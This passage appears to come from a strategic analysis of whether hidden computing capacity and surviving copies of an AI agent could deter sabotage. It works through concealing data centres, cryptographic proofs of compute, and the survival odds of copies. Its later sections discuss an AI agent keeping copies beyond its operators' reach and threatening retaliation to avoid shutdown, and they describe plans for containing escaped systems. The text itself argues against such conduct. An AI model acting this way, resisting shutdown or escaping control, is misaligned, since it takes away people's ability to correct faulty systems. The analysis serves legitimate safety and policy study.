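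A state could install many spare parts instead, though this would be slow and expensive. It would also need shipyards that can build pressure vessels, and a kind of cable-laying ship of which there may be only 20 or 30 worldwide. Satellites and ship-tracking systems would be most likely to detect the project while these shipyards and ships were working on it. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a state wanting to hide computing would more likely put it underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial site.

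Hiding computing capacity depends on the people involved keeping it secret. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden data centres or training spread over many small ones, but note that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more confident, judging it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

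Without an agreement, China's total computing capacity remains uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing were smuggled into China through 2025. Adding the roughly 1.2 million that China acquired legally or made itself brings the total to about 1.5 to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered. Even if the total is in doubt, the location of the chips may not be, because smuggled chips may sit in large data centres that satellites can photograph.

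The most optimistic figures assume that governments cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a joint American and Chinese inspection system. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, discussing the same plan, estimate that about 99 per cent of relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

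These results should reassure a treaty inspector more than an attacker. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out, someone who has to cheat in secret fails if they are caught even once. Suppose a state has five hidden sites, each leaving ten separate traces, and a rival has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each trace. The rival has a 65 per cent chance of finding any given site. It will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to expose a treaty violation, since the chance that all five stay secret is about 0.5 per cent. But the chance that at least one site stays hidden is 88 per cent, so a strike meant to destroy all five would probably fail.

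### Whether hidden capacity protects a project

Sabotage is pointless if the project can carry on elsewhere. Let $r$ be the chance that a project would give its owner dominance if nobody interfered, $V$ the rival's loss if that happened, and $K$ the cost of sabotage, including the risk of escalation. Let $h$ be the chance that the owner has hidden enough capacity to continue regardless. The rival gains from sabotage if

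$$(1-h)rV>K.$$

Suppose $r$ is 10 per cent, $V$ is 1,000 and $K$ is 50. If the owner has hidden nothing, sabotage is worth 100 to the rival, more than $K$, so the rival attacks. If the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner has hidden enough capacity to make sabotage fail, sabotage is worth 40, less than $K$, so the rival holds back. Hidden capacity deters by making an attack likely to fail, rather than by threatening the attacker with harm as a hidden missile does.

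Hiding may also change what the rival thinks the project is for. A government that finds evidence of secret data centres might raise its estimate of $r$ from 10 to 20 per cent. Sabotage would then be worth 80, which again exceeds the cost. To deter it, the owner would have to persuade the rival that the chance of enough hidden capacity was at least 75 per cent.

As with Iran's new bunkers, construction is probably the most dangerous period. If the rival expects $h$ to rise from zero this year to 80 per cent in two years, it has a strong reason to attack now. Underground data centres would take years to build, so this period could be long.

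Even successful concealment may lead the rival to choose a different target. Suppose $r$ is 20 per cent and $h$ is 80 per cent, so sabotage of the known data centres is worth only 40. The rival might instead be able to force the project to stop, at a cost of 150, by attacking or threatening something else its owner values. This would be worth 200 however well the owner had hidden its chips. The top step of the MAIM ladder, which includes threats against targets unrelated to AI, is an example.

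Wildeford and Delaney consider secrecy as an alternative to MAIM. The United States could harden its AI projects, make their progress hard to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on where the limits lie. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a secretive and heavily fortified race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". If a rival fortified its projects despite demands for openness, they would take that as confirmation that it was seeking dominance.

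Whether hidden computing capacity could deter an attack depends largely on whether the state already has other ways to retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could threaten to use them if the other attacked its data centres. Hidden computing would give the attacker a second reason to hold back. A state without nuclear weapons would be closer to Iran's position after June 2025. Hiding part of a project that its rivals fear would be more likely to hasten an attack than to prevent one, unless the state could finish hiding it before they noticed.

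How much hidden capacity is enough also depends on its purpose. To win a race, a secret project has to keep up with rivals that can use their chips openly. If 1.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips were missing, those 300,000 or so chips would be enough for three clusters of the size Teague and colleagues studied, but far behind the leaders' capacity. Running a finished model takes much less capacity than training a new one. A hidden reserve too small to win the race might therefore still keep an existing AI system working after an attack, and that system might be able to retaliate.

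### Copies as survivors

An attacker might instead want to disable every copy of an AI agent that acts either for a government or on its own account. Nobody has fought such a conflict, so there is no record to compare with China's or Israel's. The case for deterrence rests on an analogy with hidden missiles. For the analogy to hold, the attacker must believe that some copies may survive, and that those copies would have computing capacity, could do serious harm and would choose to do it. The attacker must also have no easy way to find out whether these beliefs are true.

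The analogy looks strongest on survival. The 200 MX missiles would have needed thousands of shelters and tens of billions of dollars, while an extra copy of a model costs little beyond its storage. Under the formula used for missiles, at least one of 1,000 copies would almost certainly survive even if each had only a 1 per cent chance, provided the copies survive or fail independently.

But identical copies are unlikely to fail independently. They all share the same security flaws, and a single stolen list could reveal where every copy is stored. The table adds a 40 per cent chance of a common failure that disables every copy.

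| Number of copies | Chance of a survivor if copies are independent | Chance of a survivor with a 40% risk of common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 38% |
| 300 | 95% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | just under 60% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 60% |

After the first few hundred copies, more of them add almost nothing, however cheap they are.

Using varied systems instead of identical copies would lower the risk that they all fail for the same reason, as mixing missile types does, but this is harder for an AI agent to achieve. A system different enough not to share the original's flaws might also have different aims and see no reason to avenge it. Mixed missile forces avoid this problem because missiles have no aims of their own and all fire on the same government's orders.

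An attacker can also study a copy in a way that it cannot study a hidden missile. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could fully protect their models from a superpower. An attacker with its own copy could test methods on it until it found one that worked on every copy. This is worse for the defender than the stolen map in the earlier missile example, because the thief also gets a working copy of the force itself.

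### From a stored copy to a threat

A stored AI copy is a threat only if it has chips, electricity and usually a network connection, and someone to maintain the machines. Suppose only five data centres could run the stored copies, and each centre has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one survives is 41 per cent, whether there are 1,000 copies or a million.

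Counting copies alone therefore overstates the size of the force. An attacker targeting a government's AI system can largely ignore the number of copies and count data centres instead. The estimates of how well a state could hide its computing capacity also apply here.

Governments may also gain ways to disable chips without finding them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that need regular permission to keep working and lock themselves if they leave an approved area. The proposal is meant to prevent smuggling, but if such chips became common, withdrawing permission could disable every system that ran on them at once. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such controls to be perfect, and older chips would lack them.

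If a copy survived with enough computing capacity, it might have advantages over a missile, which can be used only once. The copy could keep acting and, if it found more capacity, run more copies of itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and in the use of biological weapons. They warn that if one sufficiently powerful AI escaped, people might never regain control. If an agent were that capable, even a small chance that a copy had survived should worry an attacker.

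The harm a surviving AI copy could do is much harder to estimate than that of a nuclear warhead. Tests of a warhead show roughly what it would do to a city. The harm an AI agent could do depends on its abilities and on what it can reach after the attack, when its opponents are expecting it and have begun to cut off its access. Many systems that can do useful work could not do enough damage to deter a government. Others might be able to do so only with help from people, or from machines that the attack had also disabled.

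An AI agent with surviving copies might still be unwilling to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott argued that a nuclear threat can be believable because leaders may react in anger. An AI agent might not become angry, and once an attack had destroyed most of its copies, retaliation might achieve nothing for it, so it might do better to stay quiet. A developer could train a system to retaliate automatically, but this would recreate the dangers of a doomsday machine, including retaliation for an accident that looked like an attack.

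Copies also make this problem worse. Among 20 missile crews, one might fire even if most would not. Identical copies given the same information would tend to decide the same way, so if one would hold back, the others probably would too.

Suppose an attacker accepts the 60 per cent chance of a surviving copy. It then sees a 40 per cent chance that the copy has enough computing, a 30 per cent chance that it could do serious harm, and a 50 per cent chance that it would choose to. Together these give

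$$0.60\times0.40\times0.30\times0.50=0.036,$$

or a 3.6 per cent chance of serious retaliation. That falls short of Healey's 5 per cent. Without the common failure it would be 6 per cent. The figures are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones, but they show why a million more copies would be a poor substitute for one more data centre.

### Whether the doubt would last

An attacker that can easily find out what would survive will not stay in doubt for long. It might look for hidden data centres, trace chip sales or recruit someone who maintains the machines. Lawfare reports that more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres rent space to several companies in the same building, where another tenant or a repair worker may be able to reach a company's machines. Concealing what runs inside a known building may therefore be difficult.

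A stolen copy could help an attacker judge whether the real agent would retaliate, as well as find its flaws. The attacker could put the copy through thousands of simulated attacks and count how often it retaliated. No government has ever been able to test an enemy leader this way. The results would be unreliable if the copy recognised the tests, or if instructions or later training had changed how the real agent behaved. But an attacker that saw the copy hold back 10,000 times would have some reason to think the real agent might do the same.

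AI could also make deception easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and widely available and fill the world with disinformation and noise, which will make human spies more valuable. A state that wanted to exaggerate its hidden computing capacity could create false records and signals, though a single well-placed employee might expose the deception.

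The premise that an attacker's doubt will last looks weaker, on balance, for AI copies than for mobile missiles. Some doubt might last for years, particularly about whether a small data centre existed, but one theft could answer several of the attacker's questions at once.

### Proving strength without exposing it

If an AI developer could prove its strength without revealing anything useful to an attacker, it would no longer have the good reason to stay silent that owners of hidden missiles have, and the unravelling argument would apply.

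Cryptography makes some proofs of this kind possible. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. Anyone with the file can reproduce the hash, but it is practically impossible to recover the file from the hash or to find another file that matches. A developer that publishes a model's hash today can later show that it had the model at the time, without having revealed it in the meantime. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests recording hashes of a model's versions with an independent body during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, and a secure facility would check it without making it public.

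These methods are meant to catch cheating at data centres that inspectors already know about. They show that a file existed or that a record is accurate, but not that a copy is somewhere safe or would have chips to run on after an attack.

A state might also prove how much computing capacity it has by solving a problem. Suppose its known data centres can do at most 100 units of work in a day. A rival sets a new problem that takes at least 150 units to solve but has an answer that is easy to check. A correct answer within a day would show that the state had at least 50 units of capacity elsewhere, without revealing where. START I made a similar separation between the quantity of mobile missiles and their location. The proof would fail if the state had found a shortcut or the rival had underestimated the capacity of the known data centres. Even a valid proof would not show whether the extra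 capacity could survive an attack.

An agent can demonstrate many skills just as safely by solving hard problems in public, but the skills that matter most for retaliation are harder to show. If the threat depends on a weakness in the victim's computer systems, a demonstration would reveal that weakness, as with the secret American weapons that Green and Long studied.

Software could probably prove some of its strength easily, such as its general ability, but not its chance of surviving an attack. There would also still be reasons for secrecy. In a world of preventive sabotage, a state that proved it had secret computing capacity would give its rivals the evidence they needed to attack, and an AI agent that proved it had copies beyond its operators' reach would give people a very good reason to shut it down.

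### The objection from safety

An AI agent might use deterrence to stop its own developer from switching it off when it is faulty, whereas deterrence usually sounds desirable because it prevents war. People need to be able to switch an AI system off because they cannot be sure that they have built it correctly. If an agent could threaten retaliation for being switched off, people could no longer correct their mistakes, and the agent would be most likely to use the threat when something had gone wrong with it.

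The threat may not even protect the agent. Let $D$ be the harm it could do, $p$ the chance that it would do this harm in response to a shutdown, and $q$ the chance that it would do the same harm if people left it running. Let $B$ be the benefit of keeping it. People who weigh only expected gains and losses should shut it down if

$$(q-p)D>B.$$

Being more dangerous does not necessarily make an agent safer from shutdown. If people think it is more likely to do harm when left alone than when attacked, then $q$ is larger than $p$, and a larger $D$ strengthens the case for shutting it down. The threat deters only if people believe that the agent would retaliate if attacked but would otherwise be fairly harmless. Evidence that it had prepared to retaliate would make it hard to keep believing that it was otherwise fairly harmless.

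An expected rise in $p$ adds to the pressure to shut the agent down early. Suppose $D$ is 1,000, $B$ is 20 and $q$ is 5 per cent, so leaving the agent alone has an expected loss of 50. If $p$ is 1 per cent today, shutting it down has an expected loss of 30, including the lost benefit. If $p$ reaches 6 per cent next year, the expected loss from a shutdown will rise to 80. People who think this is likely should shut the agent down now, even if they would have preferred to wait for better evidence about it.

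Doubt about where copies are could also lead to a much wider shutdown. Suppose it is next year, and switching off only the agent's known machines would bring an expected loss of 80, which deters people from doing it. They might decide to also switch off many other systems that could be running copies. If this gave up benefits worth 35 but cut the chance of retaliation to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be 40, which is less than the loss from leaving the agent alone. The wider shutdown would also harm everyone who relied on the other systems.

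Deterrence might work better between two AI agents in conflict. If each doubted that it could destroy every copy of the other, both might hold back from attacking, which could spare people the damage from a fight between them. But people would then have to live with two agents that could do serious harm and were hard to switch off, and that would give people reasons to disable both.

A wider shutdown is practical only while most computing is physically accessible. Leicht notes in *Escape Velocity* that discussions of how to stop a runaway AI usually end up at data centres, which soldiers can enter and power stations can cut off. He expects that much of the computing capacity added in the 2030s could be in orbit, where both would be harder. If so, the comparison between surviving computing capacity and surviving missiles would be stronger, and governments worried about losing control would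 have more reason to insist, before launch, on a reliable way to switch the computers off.

The AI Futures Project's plan for powerful AI systems that might resist is to keep them in closely guarded data centres, with connections too slow to copy a model out in a reasonable time, and to have other AI systems monitor them. Astral Codex Ten reports that if a system escaped or came close to escaping, people would be ready to trade with it rather than treat it purely as an enemy. This offer could give the system something to lose by retaliating, but it could also reward escape unless the terms were worse than those for staying.
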